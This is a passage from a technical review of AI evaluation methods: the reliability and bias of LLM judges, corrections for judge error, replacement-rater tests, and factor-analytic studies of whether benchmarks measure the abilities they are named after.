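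Choi and colleagues set two standards for a stable judge. The spread of quality among outputs with the same grade should vary by less than 10% from prompt to prompt, and at least 70% of the variance in the quality estimates should reflect real differences rather than uncertainty. No judge met both standards on all 20 criteria, and GPT-4o met both on six. On the six criteria for images, every judge passed the 70% standard but failed the 10% one, so reporting only the first would have hidden the variation across prompts. In a follow-up test on dialogues, more detailed instructions made most judges more stable.

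Only judges that pass this stage should then be compared with people. Choi and colleagues compare the distributions of the judge's and the humans' quality estimates. This is a weak test by itself, since two raters can have identical distributions but rank the outputs in opposite orders. Their breakdown by human grade is more informative. For the coherence of summaries, the judges' estimates rise steadily with the human grade, so the judges could be recalibrated to the human scale. For the visual quality of edited images, the estimates level off or fall as the human grade rises, which suggests that the judges were assessing something else.

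### How much agreement is due to chance?

The main claim of Norman and colleagues is that raw agreement with people overstates a judge's ability on MT-Bench by 34 to 41 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge there, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Rearranging the kappa formula gives the chance agreement that these figures imply:

(0.849 − 0.511) ÷ (1 − 0.511) = 0.69

A chance agreement of 0.69 is too high for these labels. The paper describes them as balanced between a win for one answer, a win for the other and a tie, which gives a chance agreement of about 0.33, or 0.50 without ties. For two labels to give 0.69, both raters would have to favor the same label, each using it about 81% of the time.

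The two figures probably cover different sets of pairs. Norman and colleagues say that raw agreement excludes pairs that people called a tie. They do not say this about kappa, and their explanation of the gap assumes chance agreement of one-third, which requires all three labels. If kappa includes ties, the judge's raw agreement on the full set would be 0.511 × 0.67 + 0.33, or about 0.67. That is plausible, since Haldar and Hockenmaier found that GPT-4 matched people on 67% of their MT-Bench pairs with ties included.

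If this explanation is right, about 18 of the 34 points come from dropping ties and only about 16 from chance. Norman and colleagues plan to release the verdicts, which would settle the question. Their results on RewardBench, which has only two labels, support the explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement of 0.937 and kappa of 0.873 on that benchmark differ by only 6 points and imply a chance agreement of 0.50, the value expected for two balanced labels.

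Their advice to report kappa beside raw agreement is still sound, provided both are calculated on the same pairs. Success on one benchmark does little to predict success on another, and this finding does not depend on kappa. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the human labels on 84% of MT-Bench pairs but only 66% of JudgeBench pairs, and its rank by kappa fell from fifth to twentieth.

### Do specific criteria make judges agree with people?

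OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% between experts. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.2% agreement for its judge and 99.8% between experts. MKA is Google DeepMind's benchmark of 200 professional tasks involving drawings, charts and scans. Its judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, opens the finished files, runs code on them and marks them against an average of 71 pass-or-fail criteria per task. For 50 of the tasks, three experts marked a selection of the same criteria without knowing which system had done the work.

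Both studies used the same formula for agreement, and chance does not explain the difference between their results. After correction for chance, the GDPval grader's agreement is at most 0.31, while the MKA judge's kappa is 0.91.

Singh and colleagues say their experts agreed almost unanimously because each criterion states the value, tolerance or feature that the file should contain. Raters therefore check whether a total is correct rather than whether a report is good. Three other studies broadly fit this explanation. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, judges and people applied the same decision rubric. In *T1-Bench* (2026), judges and people graded conversations from 1 to 5 for coherence and helpfulness. In *PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, both groups used four-point scales.

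| Study | What raters decided | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which piece of work is better | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *T1-Bench* | Coherence and helpfulness, 1 to 5 | Rank correlation 0.46 and 0.53 | Alpha 0.69 and 0.66 |
| *PHMForge* | Realism, difficulty and correctness, four points | Alpha 0.61 | Alpha 0.74 to 0.82 |
| *SciIntBench* | A decision under a shared rubric | About 91%, kappa 0.86 to 0.87 | Not comparable |
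| MKA | Whether a file meets a specific criterion | 96.2%, kappa 0.91 | 99.8% |

The studies differ in much more than their criteria, though. The GDPval grader dates from 2025, and the MKA judge is a much newer model with better tools. Singh and colleagues left out low-weight criteria, so their figure may not hold for minor formatting checks. The PHMForge judge reviewed 30 of the benchmark's own test scenarios rather than grading answers. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) omits this detail when it cites the PHMForge alpha of 0.61 as evidence that model judges are weaker raters than experts.

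Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. The PHMForge judge rated the same scenarios on three questions. Its alpha was 0.71 on whether a scenario's reference answer was correct, but only 0.55 on realism and 0.58 on difficulty. Agreement was highest on correctness, which is the easiest of the three to check.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested clarified rubrics with five judges on three datasets and found that the judges agreed more with each other but no more with people. A clarified rule can be easy to apply and still differ from the one people have in mind. MKA avoids this problem because professionals in each field wrote the criteria and supplied the expected values.

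Agreement among model judges is a poor substitute for a comparison with people. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks from real workplace sessions, two model judges' scores on visual outputs had a rank correlation of 0.87. But the main judge's correlation with people was −0.26 on 24 visual outputs, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.60 to 0.16. On 24 text outputs, its correlation with people was 0.79.

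Specific criteria probably explain much of MKA's result, but they also shift the hard decisions from the grader to whoever writes the rubric. Two experts can agree on whether a report contains a risk table but disagree on whether it needed one. Unlike MKA's graders, GDPval's had to make the second kind of decision. Researchers could isolate the effect of the criteria by having the same experts and the same judge grade one set of documents with and without them.

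Singh and colleagues describe their judge as reaching 96.4% of the agreement rate between experts. The judge compares less well when disagreements are counted, because it differed from an expert on 3.8% of criteria, while two experts differed on only 0.2%.

### Correcting for known errors

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of a system's pass rate if evaluators know how often it makes them. They need to know its sensitivity, which is the share of truly good outputs that it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails. The MKA judge failed 2.1% of the criteria that experts passed and passed 7.1% of those that experts failed, so its sensitivity is 0.979 and its specificity 0.929.

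The passes that a judge reports are a mixture of correct passes and false ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. Suppose a judge in the invented office framework has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and passes 62% of a system's replies. The corrected rate is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 ÷ 0.70, or 60%. If 600 of 1,000 replies are good, the judge passes 540 of them and 80 of the 400 bad ones. The total is 620, which matches the observed 62%.

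The correction makes the estimate less precise. Evaluators have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have also labelled. If the office has 100 good and 100 bad replies for this purpose, the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 52% to 68%, and most of that uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. The uncorrected interval, 59% to 65%, is narrower only because it ignores the judge's errors.

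The correction magnifies any error in the observed rate because it divides that error by the denominator, which is 0.70 in the example. The effect is much larger for weak judges. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60 has a denominator of 0.20, so a 2-point error in the observed rate becomes a 10-point error in the corrected one. At 0.50 and 0.50, the judge is guessing and the denominator is zero, so the formula is undefined.

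### When the judge's errors favour one system

Suppose two office systems each write acceptable replies half of the time. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.80 for system X and 0.60 for system Y, perhaps because Y's bad replies are fluent and confident.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Good replies that the judge passes, as a share of all replies | 45% | 45% |
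| Bad replies that the judge passes, as a share of all replies | 10% | 20% |
| Observed pass rate | 55% | 65% |
| Corrected with the average specificity of 0.70 | 42% | 58% |
| Corrected with each system's own specificity | 50% | 50% |

Y appears to be 10 points better. Applying one shared correction to both systems divides the difference by 0.60, which widens the false gap to 17 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a shared correction can bias comparisons when the judge's error rates differ between models. A judge can agree well with people overall and still have this problem, and the five-step protocol that Norman and colleagues recommend for validating a judge does not check for it.

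A common worry is that model judges favour models from their own family. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model judge scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did, and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but this does not show that the two errors are equal.

Singh and colleagues chose an OpenAI judge partly to avoid favouring Google's Gemini, and they see no sign that it favours OpenAI's models, since GPT-6 Astra came last of the four systems they tested. But Astra could have come last by a wider margin under another judge. On MKA's harder criteria, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 56.6%, Gemini 4 Carbon 54.3% and GPT-6 Astra 50.2%. A system at this level fails about 45% of the criteria, so a false-pass rate 5 points higher for one system would add about 2.2 points to its score.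 That is about the size of the gap between Fable and Gemini, which was not statistically significant. The false-pass rates would have to differ by about 14 points to explain Fable's lead over Astra, which is less likely.

The remedy is to collect human labels for each system and compare the judge's error rates, which can take many labels. With 25 bad replies from each office system, the difference between specificities of 0.80 and 0.60 would have a standard error of about 13 points, so the office could easily miss it. With 100 from each, the standard error would be about 6 points.

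*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate a judge's overall agreement with people from fewer human labels. The method draws several candidate samples and chooses the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. People then label only that sample. This reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with random samples. The method assumes that disagreement between models predicts disagreement with people, which would be a risky assumption for material like EnterpriseClawBench's visual outputs.

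### Testing a judge as a replacement rater

None of these statistics says how good a judge has to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose to replace a human rater when the judge represents the other raters at least as well as that person does. The test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items. For the office framework it would work like this:

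1. Set rater A aside. For each of 100 replies, see how well A's label matches the labels of B and C, and how well the judge's label does.
2. Count the replies on which the judge does at least as well as A, and those on which A does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both. Suppose the totals are 88 and 85.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than A's share minus an allowance for the lower cost of a model.
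4. Repeat with B and then C set aside, and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The allowance often decides the result. With an allowance of 10 points, the judge clearly beats A, but with none it would have to be significantly better than A, and 88 against 85 is far from that. Evaluators should therefore set the allowance before they see the data. Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of the datasets.

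The test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. Its successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, drops that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha with the judge must be statistically significantly above 0.56. About 100 items are often enough.

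Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best of five prompting methods for each judge, they passed in 95, or 47%. The second figure is probably a little too high, since each judge had five chances to pass. Results depended mainly on the dataset, so a pass on one task is little reason to skip the test on another.

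Both tests depend on who the human raters are. When Haldar and Hockenmaier compared experts with crowd workers on the quality of summaries, alpha between the two groups was never above 0.25. A judge that can replace a crowd worker may therefore be unable to replace an expert. A pass also shows only that the judge is as good as a typical rater across all the outputs, so an office that wants to compare systems would have to run the test on each system's outputs separately.

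### Human agreement is not a strict ceiling

A language model judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat agreement between people as the upper limit. Suppose people label 80% of replies correctly as good or bad, their errors are independent, and good and bad replies are equally hard to label. Two people would then agree on 68% of replies, while a judge that made no errors would agree with each of them on 80%.

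| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 68% |
| One person and a judge that is right 95% of the time | 77% |
| One person and a judge that is always right | 80% |
| The majority of three people and a judge that is right 80% of the time | 74% |

A language model judge that makes fewer mistakes than the human raters agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other, because two raters disagree whenever only one of them is mistaken. Omar and colleagues found cases where replacing a human label with the judge's raised the panel's alpha. They chose a test that accepts such a judge, whereas a test of whether the panels with and without the judge are equivalent would reject it.

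The last row of the table shows a common way to make a judge look better than it is. This judge is no more accurate than any of the people, but its 74% looks better than their 68% because it was compared with a majority vote, which had already removed some of the human errors. A fair comparison tests the judge against individual raters, as Singh and colleagues did, or tests a person who did not take part in the vote against the same majority.

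A judge can also agree with raters more often than they agree with each other without being more accurate. If raters disagree because they value different things, a judge that always gives the most popular answer will do this, but it will never give the minority's answer. And if people and the judge all rate longer replies higher, they will agree often for a reason unrelated to quality. To find out which has happened, the office needs some replies whose correct label it can establish without asking a rater, for example by checking a promised refund against the customer's account.

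## Do benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after?

Scores on a "reasoning" benchmark can mostly reflect how much a model remembers, or how well it handles multiple-choice questions, even when every answer is graded correctly. Researchers can look for convergent and discriminant evidence by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models. If the benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after, two reasoning benchmarks should agree more closely with each other than either does with a knowledge benchmark.

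### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two tests may also correlate because they use the same format. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed testing several abilities, or traits, with several methods each and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose the invented office framework tests knowledge of company policy and arithmetic, each by multiple choice and by free response:

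| | Policy, multiple choice | Policy, free response | Arithmetic, multiple choice | Arithmetic, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, multiple choice | (0.75) | | | |
| Policy, free response | 0.70 | (0.75) | | |
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.75) | |
| Arithmetic, free response | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 | (0.75) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The others are correlations, calculated by assuming that 30% of the variance in each score comes from something common to all four tests, 40% from the ability, 5% from the format and 25% from error. The correlation between two tests equals the proportion of variance they share. The two policy tests share the common part and the ability (30% + 40%), so their correlation is 0.70, while the two multiple-choice tests share the common part and the format (30% + 5%), so theirs is 0.35.

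Other mixtures of the same ingredients give different patterns:

| What the two tests have in common | Distinct abilities | Method effect | One general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability but not the format | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| The format but not the ability | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

In the method-effect case, format contributes 40% of the variance and ability only 5%. The multiple-choice policy test then correlates more strongly with the multiple-choice arithmetic test than with the other policy test, so its name is misleading. If one general ability contributes 70%, tests of the same ability correlate at 0.73. This high convergent correlation is little evidence that the tests measure the ability they are named after, because every other pair correlates almost as strongly.

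Twelve systems are too few to distinguish these patterns. With twelve, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.21 to 0.91. With 53 unrelated models, it would run from about 0.53 to 0.82.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They labelled each one with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias, based mainly on how its authors described it. They then ran 53 models, ranging from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

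Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks before comparing the rankings. On four of these, the best model was barely ahead of the median one. On the other four, scores seemed to depend on following the answer format. For example, the instructions for the bAbI benchmark asked for a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions required a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong. Desai and colleagues found these format problems by comparing their rankings with those of an earlier study, but they may have missed other format problems because the two studies had only three models in common.

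They then calculated rank correlations between the remaining 48 benchmarks, and repeated the analysis for older and newer models separately:

| Average rank correlations | All 53 models | Released before October 2024 | Released later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within capability concepts, minus within safety concepts | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Within a capability concept, minus between capability concepts | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
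| Refusal with over-refusal | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |

The middle row leaves out summarization, the only capability that was distinct from the others. Among the remaining benchmarks, two reasoning benchmarks ranked models no more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. This is the pattern that one general ability would produce, and it held in both halves of the sample.

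Correlations among safety benchmarks for refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising harmful content) were often close to zero or negative, so picking a different bias benchmark could give a very different ranking. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept may have parts that need not correlate, so they do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. Their example is the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs of health.

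Over-refusal benchmarks are meant to detect models that refuse harmless requests. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on these benchmarks (correlation −0.42, with a 95% interval entirely below zero). The two scores are not interchangeable, but they may reflect the same trait, because a general tendency to refuse would raise one and lower the other.

### Testing individual answers

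Rankings use only overall scores, but Desai and colleagues also analysed AI models' individual answers on 37 benchmarks whose questions are marked right or wrong. They used an item response model, which assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the answers and predicted them in two ways, once with a single ability per AI model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer was given a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, using separate abilities should hardly improve the AUC.

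| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 | 0.0019 to 0.0024 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 | 0.015 to 0.018 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 | 0.010 to 0.011 |
| Both from the same safety concept | 0.032 | 0.0319 to 0.0326 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 | 0.060 to 0.064 |

Treating two benchmarks as measuring separate abilities helped less when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge than when both tested reasoning. The answers therefore give no more reason than the rankings do to consider reasoning and knowledge different abilities.

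The intervals are narrow because they come from resampling questions, which leaves out the uncertainty from testing these 53 models rather than others. The value for refusal and over-refusal probably overstates how separate they are, since a statistical model with one shared ability cannot represent two scores that move in opposite directions.

### Does the format matter more than the concept?

The clearest sign of a method effect comes from the bias benchmarks, several of which report separate scores for race and gender. If these scores measured racial bias and gender bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should agree better than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found instead that the average correlation between scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks. This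 could be because the benchmarks use different question formats or define bias differently, but either way, a gender-bias score depends more on the choice of benchmark than on anything specific to gender.

Their evidence on scoring formats is weaker. They tested whether a shared concept or a shared format better predicted how strongly two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks correlate. With three formats (multiple choice, free response with exact matching, and free response with a model judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only whether a model judge did the scoring, it was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

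Every benchmark in this comparison that uses a model judge is a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark uses another format. The regression therefore has little data to separate the effect of using a model judge from the effect of testing refusal. The exception is the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, a safety benchmark, whose rankings resemble those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of other refusal benchmarks. This is only one case, though, and picking the safe option from a list may be a different skill from refusing a request.

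A better test would put the same questions to the same models in both formats, as Campbell and Fiske's design requires. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a cheap way to do this. The model answers in its own words, and a second language model checks whether the answer matches the reference.

### A bias benchmark that behaves like a reasoning test

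Desai and colleagues also checked individual benchmarks they suspected of having the wrong label. One was BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one of its questions, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which one is strong. The correct response is that the passage doesn't contain the answer. A biased model might choose the man, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly.

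The test subtracts BBQ's average correlation with the other bias benchmarks from its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring the signs of the correlations. The result for BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so this score ranks models more like a reasoning benchmark than like a bias benchmark. Since reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models alike, "general capability" may be a better label than "reasoning". The bias benchmarks also correlate so weakly with each other that one of them can easily correlate more strongly with something else.

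The finding matters because companies rely on this score. It was the only bias result that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score could rise from one model to the next entirely because of better reasoning.

A fairness test from the DecodingTrust benchmark similarly fitted knowledge better than bias, with a value of 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24). In this test, models guess from personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000, and their guesses are compared across race and gender. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model that knows more about real inequalities may show larger gaps and so get a worse score. By contrast, OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, fitted its own label much better than reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, with values between −0.62 and −0.52.

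### Factor analysis

Comparing correlations pair by pair becomes unwieldy with many benchmarks. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for all the correlations together. With one factor, it treats each score as

score = loading × factor + remainder

The loading is how strongly a benchmark depends on the factor, and the remainder is whatever is specific to that benchmark, including noise. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and share only this factor, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce the whole table of correlations.

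Analysts must also decide how many factors to keep. They often start from eigenvalues, which measure the variance along each successive dimension of the scores, in units of one benchmark's variance. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce.

In the invented office matrix, the two largest eigenvalues are 2.35 and 1.05 whether the abilities are distinct or there is a method effect, so distinguishing an ability from a format requires the loadings. The second dimension separates policy from arithmetic if the abilities are distinct, and multiple choice from free response if there is a method effect. With one general ability, the two largest eigenvalues are 3.15 and 0.31, and the first dimension accounts for 79% of the variance.

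Real AI benchmarks usually look like that last case. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance in the scores of 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explained 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and gives 40–60% as the typical figure for human intelligence tests. Studies are less consistent on the number of factors. Other researchers have found three or eight, partly because they used different rules for deciding which factors to keep.

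Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening as labs release models that specialise in reasoning. The first component's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for those released after September 2024. But the later figure comes from four models on four benchmarks. Random scores for that many models and benchmarks would give the first component about 60% on average, so the decline may not be real. Krakauer calls results from such small samples provisional.

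### Removing the effect of model size

A general factor might appear only because larger models do better at most things. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tested this on 4,395 openly available models and 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles in logic, language and common sense. The average rank correlation between the parts was 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict each score from the model's parameter count, subtracted the predictions and correlated what was left.

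The average correlation fell to 0.48, so size explains some, but not most, of the common pattern. Models that did better than expected for their size on one part still tended to do so on the others.

Kearns makes the stronger claim that the general factor is a stand-in for model size. An ordinary factor analysis of these scores gave a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's own analysis, which adds size as an influence on ability and assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and score, gave two large factors with 41% and 36%. But when Kearns used the S-shaped relation without size, the two largest factors had 41% and 37%, so the split came from the S-shaped relation and adding size made almost no difference.

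The new model's abilities also predicted scores on parts of the benchmark that Kearns had held back. The average errors were smaller than those of an existing method, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.64). Many AI models on such leaderboards are also closely related. Ilić and Gignac cut an earlier version of the same leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, mostly to remove redundant ones, while Kearns kept every model with complete results.

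### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

Companies seldom publish the size of their best models, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a separate study from the one on model judges, adjusted for release date instead. It used scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026, covering twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid or practical work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line), and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (both customer service with software tools). The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

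The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 out of 12. The second was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required. Parallel analysis therefore kept only one factor, with no separate factor for the economic benchmarks.

Zhu extracted three factors anyway to see how dominant the main one was. The first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in scores on it. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that 14.9-point drop is −5.3 to 32.7, so the drop could be zero. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

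In the date-adjusted version with three factors, the four economic benchmarks loaded on the same factor, but so did a harder set of command-line tasks (0.82) and a general-knowledge test that penalizes wrong answers (0.69). Both loadings were higher than those of the two customer-service benchmarks, so "economic" would be a poor name for this factor.

Zhu then took each economic benchmark in turn, hid its scores for some of the models, and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variance, and three factors explained 80.8%. The squared error was 0.037 lower with the three factors than with the average (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1.

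An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose all pairs among twelve benchmarks correlate at 0.79, except that four economic ones correlate at 0.88 with each other. These four have something extra in common, but the second eigenvalue is only about 0.39, so parallel analysis would miss it. A plain average of the other eleven benchmarks would explain about 82% of the variance in one of the four, and the best weighting of them would explain about 85%. The prediction test can detect a small improvement like this, while parallel analysis tests whether a second factor is large. Failing to find a second factor is therefore weak evidence that benchmarks measure nothing beyond what they all share.

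Zhu's prediction result has weaknesses too:

- It depends on the method. The gain appeared with two linear methods, ridge regression and elastic net. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors made the error larger, by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods fitted the data less well to begin with, and 96 configurations give them little to learn from, but Zhu's analysis plan had not said in advance which method would count.
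- It is not specific to economic benchmarks. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, by an average of 0.048.
- A plain average gives every benchmark equal weight. Some of the gain may come from better weights rather than from additional abilities. Zhu also tried the first factor alone, but it explained only 11% of the variance, so it was not a useful comparison.
- Close relatives stayed among the predictors. The harder command-line tasks helped to predict Terminal-Bench v2.1, for example. Zhu names hiding all four economic benchmarks at once as a sharper test, but did not run it.

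Most importantly, Zhu predicted one column of a leaderboard from its other columns and used no outcome outside the leaderboard, such as the quality of work that a company accepted from a model. Neither test can therefore show whether the economic benchmarks predict economic usefulness.

### One general ability, or progress on everything at once?

High correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose that in the office framework, systems released in three successive years average 40, 50 and 60 points on both policy and arithmetic. Within each year, the two scores are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 5. Across all three years they still correlate at about 0.73, only because labs improved both skills over time.

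Real scores have such a trend. In Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), an overall estimate of capability has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that labs work towards known benchmarks. Either could raise many scores together.

The correlations remain after adjustment, which favours a general ability. Kearns still found a correlation of 0.48 after removing size, and in Zhu's data the first factor still accounted for most of the shared variance after removing date. But models released on the same day can differ greatly in size, and even models of the same size can differ in the quality of their training data. A lab with more money can train larger models on better data and raise every score, even if the underlying skills are separate.

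If labs were improving one general ability every year, subtracting the date trend would also remove much of that ability's effect on scores. Adjusted correlations therefore cannot show which of the two explanations is correct.

Krakauer separates the statistical pattern from its cause. A single number summarises most of the differences between models, but the evidence so far does not establish whether one mechanism inside the models produces this pattern. Psychologists have long known of alternatives. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests can correlate because each draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them.

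A training experiment could test better than another leaderboard whether the scores reflect a general ability or separate skills that labs usually improve together. Researchers could make several copies of one model and give some extra training in arithmetic, others in company policy, and the rest the same amount of general training. Size, date and budget would be equal. If arithmetic training raised the policy scores about as much as their shared factor predicts, that would favour a general ability. If it raised only the arithmetic scores, that would favour separate skills. Every copy should take both tests in both formats, because otherwise practice with multiple-choice questions could look like a general gain.

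Without such an experiment, comparing successive versions of a model from the same lab provides weaker evidence. If the versions that improve unusually quickly in arithmetic also do so in policy, the two skills are probably linked, though the lab may also have put extra effort into both.

A buyer can partly avoid the problem by comparing models released within a few months of each other, as Zhu recommends, because developers have had about the same time to improve them. The date trend matters more to anyone who wants to show that a benchmark predicts a later outcome. If benchmark scores and the outcome have both improved over the years, they will correlate even if the benchmark is useless for choosing between two models released in the same month.

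## How is a predictive validity study designed?

A predictive validity study tests whether AI systems' scores predict an outcome outside the test, called the criterion. Studies usually summarize the result with the validity coefficient, which is the correlation between score and criterion across systems. Most of the methods come from research on hiring tests. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology publishes guidelines for that research, the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018).

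Suppose the invented office wants to know whether its framework's scores for twelve systems predict the share of each system's replies that staff will send to customers unedited.

### From the intended use to the criterion

The rest of the design depends on how people will use the scores. An office choosing among this year's leading systems needs evidence that the scores separate those systems, while an office deciding whether to automate letters at all needs to know how many good replies to expect from a system with a given score. In *RehearsalBench*, for example, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) had language models run simulated bank call centres and forecast the effects of changes such as extra staff, then checked whether the models that forecast best in the simulation also forecast best on 33 real organisational changes. They note that this tests whether forecasting skill carries over, but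 not whether a real call centre would gain by following a model's plan.

The criterion should be as close as possible to the outcome the office cares about. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a report on measuring job performance in the US armed forces, describes two faults to look for. A deficient criterion leaves out something important. For example, a criterion based on how much staff edit replies would miss a wrong refund promise that they noticed only after sending the reply unedited. A contaminated criterion includes something irrelevant, such as the edits of one employee who rewrites every greeting. Contamination does the most harm when the irrelevant factor also affects the test scores.

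In the military data, aptitude scores correlated more strongly with a written test of job knowledge than with a hands-on test of the job itself in all 13 occupations compared. This was probably in part because the aptitude and job knowledge tests were both multiple-choice. If one model judge grades both a benchmark and its criterion, that shared method could similarly make their scores correlate.

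The office should write down its criterion, its main statistic and the result that would count as success before anyone sees the outcomes. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether eight benchmarks of common sense predict performance on eight other language tasks, such as working out what a speaker implies. About three of the 64 correlations would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. A plan written in advance also settles how to report borderline results. In the study of economic benchmarks, Zhu had predicted that the main factor's share would drop by at least 15 points, and so reported the 14.9-point drop as a failed prediction.

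### Collecting scores and outcomes

The criterion needs its own reliability estimate, for instance from two employees who judge the same replies independently. Longer observation usually makes the criterion more reliable. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, who re-examined decades of research on hiring tests, mention a study of supermarket cashiers in which working speed had a reliability of 0.80 when measured over one week and 0.95 over four weeks combined. Short tests make poor criteria because they have too few questions to measure performance reliably. One of Gevers and Daelemans's eight tasks has 31 questions, so the score of a model that would get half of such questions right has a standard error of 9 percentage points. A low correlation with that task could easily be due to noise.

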